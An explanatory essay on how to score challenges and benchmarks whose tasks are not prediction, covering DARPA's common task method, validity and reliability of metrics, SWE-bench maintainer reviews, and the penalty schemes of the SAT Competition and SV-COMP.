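# How to score a challenge when the task is not prediction

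## What a figure of merit does, and why prediction tasks get one almost free

A challenge is a contest in which many teams attempt the same published task under the same scoring rule. Organisers run challenges in machine learning, structural biology, spectroscopy, medicine and many other fields. They rank the entries by a number called the figure of merit. Engineers also use the term for any single number that compares devices, such as the efficiency of an amplifier.

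MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, illustrates the other basic terms. For some years, researchers in machine learning (the building of programs that learn a task from examples) tested new techniques on it. An entry is a program that takes an image and outputs a digit from zero to nine. Suppose the organisers want programs that can read digits wherever people write them, such as on cheques, envelopes and forms. That is the target, what they want contestants to achieve. They cannot test programs on all such digits, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Here the proxy is the share of images in one fixed collection that the program reads correctly. To compute it, they need ground truth, the answer they treat as correct for each image. In MNIST this is a label, the digit somebody recorded for the image. A program that matches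 the label on 970 of 1,000 images has a figure of merit of 97%. If a label is wrong, a program that reads the image correctly gets no credit for it.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST and that researchers regard it as essentially solved. MNIST is only a proxy for reading handwriting in practice, so the score doesn't show how well the same programs would read a smudged envelope.

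Reading digits in this way is a prediction task because the organisers score an entry by comparing its outputs with recorded answers they held back.

### How automatic scoring came to organise research

Researchers shared test data long before the common task method, which organises research around shared data, a fixed task, an automatic score and a public ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of the principles to Bill Highleyman, who wrote a thesis on recognising handwritten characters in 1959 and mailed his data to other researchers. The common task method grew out of a loss of trust in work on speech and translation.

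*Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, by the linguist Mark Liberman (2015), tells the story most fully. It begins with John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1966 Pierce chaired ALPAC, a committee that reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. The committee thought the translations were poor and recommended spending on realistic, fairly short-range goals. By Liberman's account, funders inferred a harsher verdict than the committee had stated, and US money for machine translation dried up for more than twenty years.

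Three years later Pierce wrote to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* about speech recognition, and this time he was rude. He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". His underlying complaint was about method. The work, he wrote, "has been an experience, not an experiment". A team would build an elaborate system, the system would do very little or fail in some obscure way, and nobody would learn anything definite from it.

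DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made one more attempt in the 1970s with a speech understanding project that observers came to see as a failure. Liberman dates the project to 1972–75 and says that no US research money went to speech recognition or translation between 1975 and 1986. A DARPA timeline in Olive (2006) shows the project running from 1971 to 1976 and new spoken language programs starting in 1983, which would make the gap about seven years rather than eleven.

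Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed the program that answered Pierce. Under his 1985 plan, a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would score every team's system on shared data with a well-defined metric, and the teams would have to reveal their methods to DARPA and to one another when the results came out. Each project began with a detailed evaluation plan, which the organisers wrote in consultation with researchers and published. NIST wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. The teams also got data for training and trial runs, while the organisers held back the evaluation data for periodic public tests. Church (2017) argues in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, that no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

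Neither funders nor researchers liked the method at first. Sceptics who shared Pierce's view said that you cannot turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Researchers complained that it was like being in first grade again. Liberman thinks much more than continued funding won them over, though funders did keep paying because they could now see progress. The scoring software was automatic and public, so a team could run it after every change to its system, and people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Sharing methods and results on the same data also created a culture that outsiders wanted to join. Wayne mentions in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) that AT&T was taking part in the speech evaluations voluntarily.

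It is harder to say how much of the later progress came from the scoring. By Liberman's count, none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published data set or a formal metric, while all 274 at the main computational linguistics conference of 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods. Those counts show how completely the practice spread, but not whether it caused the gains. Liberman and Wayne later wrote a history of the field, and its summary in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also credits strong multiyear funding, larger collections of linguistic data and rapidly increasing computing power.

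The statistician David Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that research moves fastest in fields that combine data anyone can obtain, code anyone can rerun, and challenges. He defines a challenge as a shared dataset, a quantified measure of performance, a set of enrolled competitors and a public leaderboard. In his account, researchers without a challenge explore the data with no defined task. Without shared code, rivals cannot build on the winner's method, as in the million-dollar Netflix contest. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, outsiders may learn the task and the algorithm but have no common dataset to try them on.

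Donoho writes that measurement boils a research contribution down "essentially to a single number". Other people can reproduce the number, argue about it and try to beat it, so a whole community comes to care about the same thing. His essay is advocacy and rests on case histories; nobody has compared similar fields that did and did not adopt a score. Donoho concedes that random tweaks can win a close contest by luck. He also remembers an older style of data analysis challenge, in which an acceptable result might be an understanding of the data or an interesting view of it. He calls the scored form that took hold in the mid-1980s radical in both its clarity and its narrowness. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues object to the narrowness. They argue that when one selection rule dominates a field, ideas that do not fit the rule have nowhere to persist, including some that might have mattered for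 another purpose.

### What held-out answers supply

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", which is to split the data into a training set and a test set. Once the organisers of a prediction challenge have made this split, they have little left to do to design a score.

A prediction task gives the organisers a known answer, because whoever collected the data also recorded what each image showed or what happened to each patient. The organisers need only hide some of those records. A short script can then compare each team's predictions with the hidden records, and it returns the same score every time. There is also little to dispute once the contest has begun, because a losing team may dislike the measure but can hardly deny that its predictions differed from the recorded answers.

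Held-out answers also supply something less obvious, an estimate of how the entry will do on cases that nobody has collected yet. Write $f$ for the program, $x_i$ for the $i$-th held-out image, $y_i$ for its label, and $\ell$ for the penalty, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error on $n$ held-out items is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

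The program with 970 right answers out of 1,000 has an error of 0.03. What the organisers would like to know is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average penalty over the whole population from which the images came. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions under which the first number is a fair estimate of the second:

- The held-out data are independent of the program, so that, for instance, nobody trained it on them.
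- The items are independent draws from one unchanging population.
- There are enough of them.

An example illustrates the last condition. With 1,000 images and an observed error of 3%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97 / 1000}$, or about half a percentage point. The expected error is probably between 2% and 4%, so a lead of half a point may well be luck. With 10,000 images, the margin shrinks from about one point to about a third of a point either way.

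Researchers often ignore the first condition. Statistical theory says to keep the test data locked away, but they put it on the internet, where popular test sets draw millions of downloads and evaluations. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that such benchmarks should have failed according to the theory, yet they worked. The guarantee is therefore weaker in practice, but the rankings have been more useful than the theory suggested.

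Scoring a prediction task still takes some work. Somebody has to produce the labels and choose the penalty for each kind of error, since a bank may care much more about a 1 misread as a 7 than about the reverse. But this is little work compared with scoring a task that has no answers to hold back.

### Six kinds of task that lack some of this

A contest may ask entrants to solve or optimise something, act, generate, infer causes, explain a system, or discover something nobody knows. The table sets each kind of task against the four things held-out answers supply.

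| Kind of task | Known answer | Cheap, repeatable scoring | Little room for dispute | Estimate of future error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving or optimising | Often missing: nobody knows the best possible result | Usually present | Usually present | Only for problems like those in the test |
| Acting | Missing for single steps; the final outcome may be clear | Partial: each attempt needs a fresh run | Present if the goal is clear | Weak where the surroundings change or react |
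| Generating | Missing: many different outputs are good | Only through a proxy | Missing | Only for the proxy |
| Inferring causes | Missing outside experiments and simulations | Present once an answer exists | Missing until then | Missing for the effects of intervening |
| Explaining a system | Missing | Mostly missing | Missing | Only for explanations that yield predictions |
| Discovering something unknown | Missing by definition | Missing | Often missing at first | Missing |

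Of the tasks that are not prediction, solving is the easiest to score. A contest to find a short delivery route through 1,000 towns needs no answer key, since a script can add up the distances and the shortest route wins. If the organisers don't know the length of the best possible route, they can still rank the entries but can't tell how much improvement is possible. Donoho's example is Benchopt, which compares optimisation algorithms by running time and accuracy.

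In an acting task, such as playing a game, driving a car or running an errand on a computer, the entry makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A recording of an expert makes a poor answer key because once the entry makes a move the expert didn't, it faces situations the recording doesn't cover. The organisers have to run the entry and score the outcome, which takes more work than comparing a column of predictions with a column of answers and makes the score depend partly on chance.

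Generation tasks gave DARPA trouble early on. In speech recognition, an organiser can compare the transcript with what the speaker said, but two good translators will produce two different texts. When DARPA took up machine translation in 1991, it committed itself to scoring translations before it had a way to score them. Wayne wrote that developing methods of evaluation would be an important part of the initial phase. Doddington (1992) called evaluation a key part of the translation program and supposed that this was partly because objective scoring was seen as a success in speech.

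Causal claims are harder to score, because ordinary data collection can't supply the right answer. Whether a drug helped a given patient depends on what happened and on what would have happened without the drug, and no record contains both. Low error on held-out data doesn't show that an entry has identified the cause. A falling barometer predicts storms well, so an entry that took the barometer for the cause of the storm would still score well. Exposing the mistake would require moving the needle by hand and checking whether a storm followed. One solution is to simulate the data, so that the organisers know the right answer. Donoho describes two contests that did this, one on finding subgroups of patients and one, NUScon, on reconstructing spectra.

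Suppose the task is to explain why a digit-reading program mistakes a certain 7 for a 1. Anyone can inspect the program and experiment on it, but nobody has a list of the true explanations. People also disagree about whether an explanation should be a rule, a highlighted patch of the image, or an account of the program's internal arithmetic.

Discovery tasks have almost none of the advantages that make prediction easy to score. The organisers can't hold back the answer because nobody knows it yet. They can judge a claimed discovery only after it arrives, and this is often slow, with experts disagreeing about the claim. People also make a particular discovery only once, so there is no second sample from which to estimate anything.

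### Recasting a task as prediction

The boundary between these tasks and prediction is blurry, and organisers often turn such a task into a prediction task. The DARPA programs did this with text understanding. In the message understanding conferences that Wayne describes, systems read Navy messages, and later news reports, and filled in the slots of a database template. Organisers could check each slot against a recorded answer, but the template left out anything the message conveyed that had no slot.

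How much is lost by recasting a scientific question as a prediction task varies a great deal. In CASP, a structural biology contest that dates from 1994, teams receive a protein's sequence and predict its three-dimensional shape, which experimenters have determined independently. This task loses very little for a biologist who needs the shape, but rather more for one who wants to know how the protein folds into it. The Fragile Families Challenge asked teams to predict life events of young people. It measured clearly how well the models forecast, and they all did badly. Some researchers then wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the scores cannot support that conclusion until someone has ruled out more ordinary explanations, such as a small sample or important influences that nobody measured.

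Recasting a task replaces its target with a proxy, and contestants compete on the proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people stand to gain by raising it. Hardt phrases the law as a warning against applying competitive pressure to statistical measurement, which every challenge does by design.

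## Deciding what success means and what a good score must do

Before choosing a quantity to count as a proxy for their target, organisers should write that target in one sentence and list what an entry could do to score well without reaching it. A good proxy is easier to choose once the target is written down. *A Framework for Challenge Design* (Mendrik and Aylward, 2021) recommends a similar order for medical imaging contests, starting with the problem, the contest's purpose and its research question, then moving to the data, the ground truth and the metric.

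SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests software repair on 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an entry gets the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A script then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass.

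A target for this contest might be "The entry writes a patch that the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, would accept." A patch could pass the tests and still miss this target because it fixes only the case the tests exercise, breaks something no test covers, or is so untidy that nobody wants to maintain it. The original fix might also have been in the entry's training data. For each such problem, the organisers can add a check, change the score, or state that the score does not account for it.

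*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates a background concept, the loose idea people start with, from a systematised concept, the definition they commit to. The measuring instrument and its measurements come after that. Here "good at fixing bugs" is the background concept, the sentence about maintainers is the systematised concept, the tests are the instrument, and a score of 60% is a measurement. Without the sentence about maintainers, organisers would have no definition to check the tests against.

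The sentence should also make clear what kind of conclusion the organisers want. Mendrik and Aylward distinguish deployment challenges, which test whether any entry solves the problem in practice, from insight challenges, which show what kinds of approach look promising. A deployment challenge needs a large random sample of realistic cases. An insight challenge can use a few cases chosen because they are instructive, but its ranking is then only a rough estimate. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) advises organisers to pick one primary question and to try the task themselves with a simple method before announcing the challenge.

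A list of shortcuts can catch problems like one described in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues. Programs that looked for collapsed lungs in X-rays scored well on the test data but did worse in the clinic. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, and the programs had learned to spot the drain. When researchers removed those images, performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that mattered clinically.

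### Seven requirements and a test for each

A good score is valid and reliable, separates good entries from better ones, has meaningful units, is practical to compute, resists gaming, and has a known floor and ceiling. An organiser can test for each of these properties before the contest opens.

Validity is the degree to which a higher score means more of the target. Psychologists speak of construct validity when the target is something abstract that nobody can observe directly, such as personality or reasoning. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists three sorts of evidence for it:

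- Content validity: the score covers the whole target. To test this, write out the parts of the target and mark which items in the contest exercise each part.
- Criterion validity: the score agrees with an outside standard. To test this, have experts judge a sample of outputs and compare their verdicts with the score.
- Convergent and discriminant validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same thing and agrees less with measures of different things.

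Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the last of these to 56 benchmarks, which are standing tests for AI models. They ran 53 language models on all of them and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation $\rho$, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They gave each benchmark a label for what its makers meant to measure. For a benchmark $b$, let $C$ be the other benchmarks with the same label and $H$ the benchmarks with some rival label. They then computed

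$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} |\rho(b,h)| \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} |\rho(b,c)|.$$

A positive $D$ means the rival label fits better. This happened with accuracy on BBQ, a social bias test, which ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. That matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Some benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject.

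These correlations give reason to suspect that a benchmark is flawed, but they can't prove it. Two bias tests may disagree because one is bad, or because their makers defined bias in different but defensible ways. Few of the benchmarks have been properly validated, so there is no trusted standard to compare the rest against.

Organizers can test a score's reliability by scoring the same entry again with a different judge, a fresh run or another copy of the scoring software. Even automatic scores can be unreliable. BLEU, a widely used score for machine translation, measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Liao and colleagues report that changing its settings can move a system's score by as much as 1.8 points, while on one dataset the top two systems were 0.14 points apart. Publishing a single scoring program removes that problem. Critics of medical imaging contests, which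 Maier-Hein and colleagues have surveyed, have found that small changes to the data can drastically reorder a leaderboard. Reliability also matters legally, as Escalante and colleagues warn that most countries require a scientific contest to be a game of skill so that it does not fall under gambling rules.

A score can be fairly reliable and still not separate good entries from slightly better ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measure this power with a ratio. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score of all the entries. The noise is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one entry, divided by that entry's own average:

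$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar{m}}{s \,/\, \bar{m}_{\text{rep}}}.$$

Suppose the entries score between 45 and 55 with an average of 50, which gives a signal of 0.2. If one entry averages 50 over repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. With a standard deviation of 4, the ratio falls to 2.5, and the organisers would struggle to defend the order of two neighbouring entries.

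Heineman and colleagues took their repeated scores from successive saved copies of a language model near the end of its training, whereas a contest organiser can rerun an entry. They checked the ratio of signal to noise by asking whether a benchmark's ranking of small models predicted its ranking of larger models trained on the same data. The ratio correlated with the share of correct predictions at 0.79, while signal or noise alone was little use for judging this. The evidence comes from model development, so it applies to contests only by analogy. One very weak entry can inflate the signal, so it makes sense to compute the ratio among the serious entries too.

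A score's units should mean something to a person who never followed the contest. That person should be able to tell what ten more points would change for a user. A plain error rate often doesn't show this. Escalante and colleagues point out that sending a sick patient home may be worse than asking a healthy one to take another test. An error rate of 5% counts both mistakes equally, so a hospital can't tell from it what would happen to its patients. Other measures change meaning from one dataset to the next. Normalised mutual information, which researchers use to judge how well a program groups similar items, gives higher values on datasets with more categories, regardless of how well the program has done.

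Organisers can check whether scoring is feasible by multiplying the number of outputs by the time needed to score each one. If 50 teams each submit 100 outputs and an expert needs 20 minutes per output, one round takes about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year for one person. Escalante and colleagues describe a contest in which entrants studied American football data and proposed rule changes to make punt plays safer. Organisers of such open-ended contests have to score every submission by hand against a rubric after the deadline. These contests also attract far fewer entrants than prediction contests.

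Organisers can test whether a score can be gamed by having someone on their side try to raise it without doing the task. The resulting cheating entries are one kind of control entry.

The floor is what an entry with no skill would score, and the ceiling is what a perfect entry would score. In one dataset of questions about pictures, a program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a..." was right 87% of the time, so a score of 90% on those questions is close to the floor. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were wrong, ambiguous or impossible, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 was more critical. Human performance is a poor substitute for a known ceiling because people differ. When five people labelled images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their error rates ranged from 2.7% to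 8.1%.

### When the requirements conflict

No score does well on all seven. The most common conflict is between a cheap automatic score and an expensive expert one. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much the two can differ. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed patch to a project.

METR asked four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI systems and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR treated 68% as the highest achievable rate and divided each AI system's acceptance rate by it, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was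 still about 24 points below the automatic score on average. Without the correction, the gap was about 35 points.

Some rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The comparison puts the AI systems at some disadvantage, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

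In a contest, an automatic score that exaggerates how good the entries are still ranks them correctly if it exaggerates equally for all of them. METR's results give some reason to doubt that it does, because GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the tests don't measure code quality. Liao and colleagues cite cases in translation where human judges reversed BLEU's ranking.

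The expert score was closer to the target than the tests were, but much less consistent. The maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had already accepted. The tests, by contrast, can check every patch again with almost no effort.

Organisers can use both automatic scores and human judges, as the yearly machine translation contest WMT did in 2025. That August, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published an automatic ranking, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, so that teams could work on their papers. They warned that it might favour systems that produce several candidate translations and use an automatic score to choose among them. The official ranking would rest on human evaluation, which they considered more reliable. Professional annotators did this evaluation, mostly by marking the stretches of text that contained errors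 (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A contest with less money could have experts judge a random sample and publish, alongside the automatic ranking, how far their judgements differed from the automatic scores.

### How often organisers skip the definition

*Are We Learning Yet?* draws on 107 survey papers that criticise evaluation across machine learning. Liao and colleagues sort the failures into two groups. Internal failures make a result wrong even within the contest itself. They include scoring software that differs between teams, errors in the test data, overuse of one test set, and comparison with weak baselines. In recommender systems, for instance, a carefully tuned older method beat all the newer ones. External failures limit how far success in the contest carries over to anything else. The metric or the data may match the target poorly,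 and a claim to have beaten humans may hold only for the one test.

The 107 papers show what kinds of failure occur, but not how common each one is, because people write such papers when they have found something wrong. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched six leading conferences for papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts read the 445 that qualified. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, even though an argument could count as evidence. Just 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

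Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer, which is easy to compute, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but also easy to game, while free text is more realistic but harder to score.

The review covers only what authors wrote down, and a benchmark may be sound even if its authors never argued that it was. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Still, the gap between the 78% who defined the target and the 53% who defended the measure suggests that many people don't check the score against their own definition.

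The problem predates language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024 and found 22 recurring complaints about evaluation in language processing, including some about validity. Many of these are still missing from the checklists that research institutions give to authors.

### Sparck Jones's objection

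Karen Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, made a deeper criticism of the DARPA contests and did not think that better definitions of the same kind would be enough. The contests scored each system in isolation. She advised, "Don't look at the system, look at its role", arguing that a system's value depends on the setting in which somebody uses it.

In one of her examples, a user searches for information about modern laser printing. System A ranks a document about lasers, with a paragraph on printing, fifth. It ranks a document about printing, with a very similar paragraph on lasers, tenth. System B reverses their positions. After ten results, the two systems have the same formal score because they have found the same relevant documents. But the user reads the results in order and learns from the first document before reaching the second, so what the user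 knows partway through the list depends on the system.

Sparck Jones argues that accuracy scores can mislead even in speech recognition, where a transcript is either right or wrong, because few people want a transcript for its own sake. In a spoken inquiry about flights, a system that mishears part of the first request can ask a follow-up question and end up with the same information after the same number of turns. The word error rate still includes the mistake, even though it made no difference to the traveller. She thought the objection was stronger for summaries, because the right summary of a text depends on who will read it and why.

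The obvious reply is that only a narrow measure can be repeated. Users differ, they learn, and they can't repeat a search without being influenced by the first one. A team that wants to test its system every hour can't recruit new users every hour. Sparck Jones concedes that controlled tests improved speech recognition and helped the field settle on an effective general method, and that testing with users is hard and expensive. She also accepts that some components, such as a program that analyses grammar, have no direct users and need an artificial test.

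Her remaining disagreement is about timing. She argues that narrow tests suit a young technology, but that text retrieval already had a solid core by 2001, when teams were still chasing small percentage gains in average precision over 1,000 results. As a technology matures, further gains on a narrow measure become a weaker guide to how useful it is. Organisers need a narrow score for everyday work because it is repeatable, but repeatability gives no reason to believe that the score still tracks what users need. To check that, they have to go back to users now and then, as DARPA did when it tested whether automatic summaries helped people judge which documents were relevant.

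### Matching the score to the task

The right scoring method depends on what the organisers can know and check. Even when the check is mechanical, organisers must still choose what to reward. In an optimisation contest, for example, they can reward the best result or the time an entry takes to reach a given precision. The table gives a starting point for each kind of task, and many contests combine two methods.

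| Kind of task | Way of scoring | What the organisers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving or optimising | Mechanical check | Run a script that confirms the result is valid and measures its cost, length or speed | The test problems may differ from the ones people need solved |
| Acting | Mechanical check of the outcome; judges where the outcome is unclear | Run the entry several times and inspect how each run ends | Luck affects the score, and an entry may reach the goal by unacceptable means |
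| Generating | Similarity to references for frequent feedback; judges for the final ranking | Compare outputs with good examples, then ask people or AI models to assess them | Good but unusual outputs lose points, and judges disagree |
| Inferring causes | Planted answer; test of consequences where an experiment is possible | Simulate data with a known cause, or intervene and see whether the predicted effect follows | Simulated data may be simpler than real data |
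| Explaining a system | Planted answer; test of consequences | Build in a known mechanism, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict or change what the system does | A planted mechanism may be easier to find than a natural one, and a useful explanation may still be wrong |
| Discovering something unknown | Threshold for a discovery, usually with a panel of judges | State in advance what evidence will count, then examine each claim | Checking is slow, and the threshold may exclude an unexpected discovery |

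## Tasks whose results a machine can check: counting successes, time and effort

Some results are hard to produce but easy to check. Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)", where each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false. A script can confirm at once that the formula is true when y and z are true. Finding true-or-false values that make a formula true is much harder when the formula is long, since 100 letters allow more than $10^{30}$ combinations. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to verify hardware and automate planning.

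When a machine can check the results, contest organisers rarely need to argue about whether an entry succeeded. They still have to decide what penalties to set for failures and for wrong answers, and how much credit to give a slow or wasteful success.

### The price of an unsolved problem

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, a penalised average runtime. For $N$ problems and a time limit of $T$ seconds,

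$$\text{PAR-2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{if the solver finishes problem } i \text{ in } t_i \le T \text{ seconds,} \\ 2T & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A lower score is better. The time limit in the main track is 5,000 seconds, so an unsolved problem counts as 10,000. The SAT Competition organisers define the score as an average, while the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* defines it as a sum. Both rank the solvers in the same order because all solvers face the same problems.

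Suppose there are ten problems. Solver A solves all ten in 3,000 seconds each, so its score is 3,000. Solver B solves nine in 1,000 seconds each and runs out of time on the tenth, which counts as 10,000 seconds. Its score is (9 × 1,000 + 10,000) / 10 = 1,900, and it wins because a lower score is better. A would have won if the contest had counted only solved problems.

In the 2025 SAT Competition, the parallel solver that solved the most satisfiable formulas, 172, came third. The winner solved 171 and the runner-up 169, but both were faster on average. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), who presented these results in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, say the point of PAR-2 is to favour faster solvers instead of only counting solutions.

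The factor of two is a choice, and *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* gives the general form, which counts a timeout as $\lambda$ times the limit for some $\lambda \ge 1$. In the example above, B wins if $\lambda$ is below 4.2 and A wins if it is above. Before the 2009 contest, the SAT Competition organisers asked whether a solver's speed should make up for an unsolved problem at all. They thought the answer probably depended on the user, and let the competitors vote on a scoring scheme.

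To inform the vote, they recalculated earlier results under the rival schemes. One scheme added up the logarithms of the running times, on the grounds that people notice the difference between 100 and 1,000 seconds but hardly care about the difference between 100 and 200. On one set of problems, the solver MiniSat had solved 71 and the solver SATzilla 69. Under the logarithmic scheme, SATzilla ranked higher with a penalty factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, but MiniSat ranked higher with a factor of 10,000.

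The older "purse" scheme changed the order far more. It gave extra credit for solving problems that other solvers failed to solve, and on the same set a solver that had solved only 37 problems got the top purse score. The organisers objected that a third solver's results could make two solvers swap places. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* calls such a measure relative, and calls a measure like PAR-2 absolute because it depends only on a solver's own results.

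PAR-2 has some side effects that an organiser might not want:

- A solver that needs 4,999 seconds pays 4,999, and one that needs 5,001 pays 10,000, though no user would notice the difference. Developers therefore have a strong reason to tune their solvers to the limit.
- Cutting a problem from 10 seconds to 1 is a tenfold improvement but saves only nine points. Cutting another from 4,000 seconds to 3,900 saves a hundred.
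- The average depends on the mix of problems. Each team in the main track must bring 20 new ones, and at least ten of these should be problems that its own solver can finish within an hour. That keeps the test fresh but may tilt it towards the home team, so the organisers limit how many they use from each participant.

Other contests in the field have not settled on one scoring method. The 2026 contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle related problems, switched its main ranking to PAR-2 and kept the old count of definitive answers as a secondary ranking, according to the PB26 competition page. Publishing both takes no extra work, and a user who cares only about getting an answer can use the secondary ranking.

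### The price of a wrong answer

A solver can also report that a formula has no solution. No single combination of values proves this, so the solver has to write out a proof, which a separate program checks. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that disqualified any solver that gave a wrong answer, however well it did elsewhere. The organisers disqualified six of the 64 entries to the main track for proposing solutions that did not satisfy the formula. They moved four more to a track with looser rules because their proofs were invalid.

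PAR-2 leaves out the time it takes to check a proof. Checking a proof takes about as long as finding it, according to Codel and colleagues, and the checker had 45,000 seconds for a proof that the solver had to find in 5,000. They asked whether a future track should score the two times together. In 2026 the research group SAtRes entered a parallel solver, Mallob, that solved 300 problems within 1,000 seconds each and won its track. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the group also entered a version that checked its proofs as it ran, which gave much more confidence in each result but ranked significantly lower.

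Disqualification works when an answer is certainly wrong. SV-COMP, a yearly contest for programs that look for faults in other programs, uses a finite penalty instead. Each task consists of a program and a property, such as "this program never uses memory it has already released". The entry, a verifier, can answer "true" (the property holds), answer "false" (it doesn't), or give no answer and score zero. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, list the points, which have stood since 2021:

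| Answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +2 | −32 |
| "False" | +1 | −16 |

Suppose a verifier would answer "true" with probability $p$ of being right. It gains on average if

$$2p - 32(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \tfrac{32}{34} \approx 94.1\%.$$

The condition for "false" is also $p > 16/17$. One wrong answer cancels the points from sixteen right ones of the same kind, so a verifier should give no answer unless $p$ exceeds this threshold.

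Most guesses would fail anyway, because SV-COMP usually requires a witness, a file with evidence for the answer, and another program, a validator, has to confirm it. A right answer scores zero if its witness isn't confirmed, but a wrong answer still gets the full penalty. If validators confirmed only half of a verifier's correct witnesses, a "true" answer would have to be more than about 97% likely to be right for the verifier to gain points on average.

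The scoring is weakest where the contest can't yet check the evidence. For some properties and kinds of program, including many tasks on memory safety, nobody has a working format for a witness that the program is correct, so a correct answer of "true" gets two points without one. In a category of 100 such tasks where 95 programs are safe, a verifier that always answered "true" without reading the programs would score 95 × 2 − 5 × 32 = 30 points. With 90 safe programs, it would score −140. An organiser who uses this kind of penalty should check the share of each answer in every category and include a control entry that always gives the more common answer.

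Whether 94% is high enough depends on what people use the verdict for. Someone checking the software in a pacemaker would hardly accept a tool that was wrong once in 17 answers, though such a tool would break even here. On the other hand, a finite penalty limits the damage if the organisers' own expected answer is wrong. Participants may challenge an expected answer, and the organisers exclude from scoring any task they changed after the freeze, which falls about two weeks before training ends.

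In SV-COMP's separate contest for validators, many tasks have no expected answer. The organisers take a vote among the validators and accept the result if at least two answered and at least 75% agree. A validator that is right when most others are wrong can lose 16 or 32 points, unless its developers persuade the community that the vote was mistaken.

The higher reward for "true" also affects who wins. In the 2026 results from SV-COMP, which uses speed only to break ties, UAutomizer came first overall and Symbiotic third. When the organisers counted only the points for "false" answers, which show how well a tool finds bugs, Symbiotic came first and UAutomizer third. UAutomizer won when they counted only the points for "true", and Symbiotic was not in the top three.

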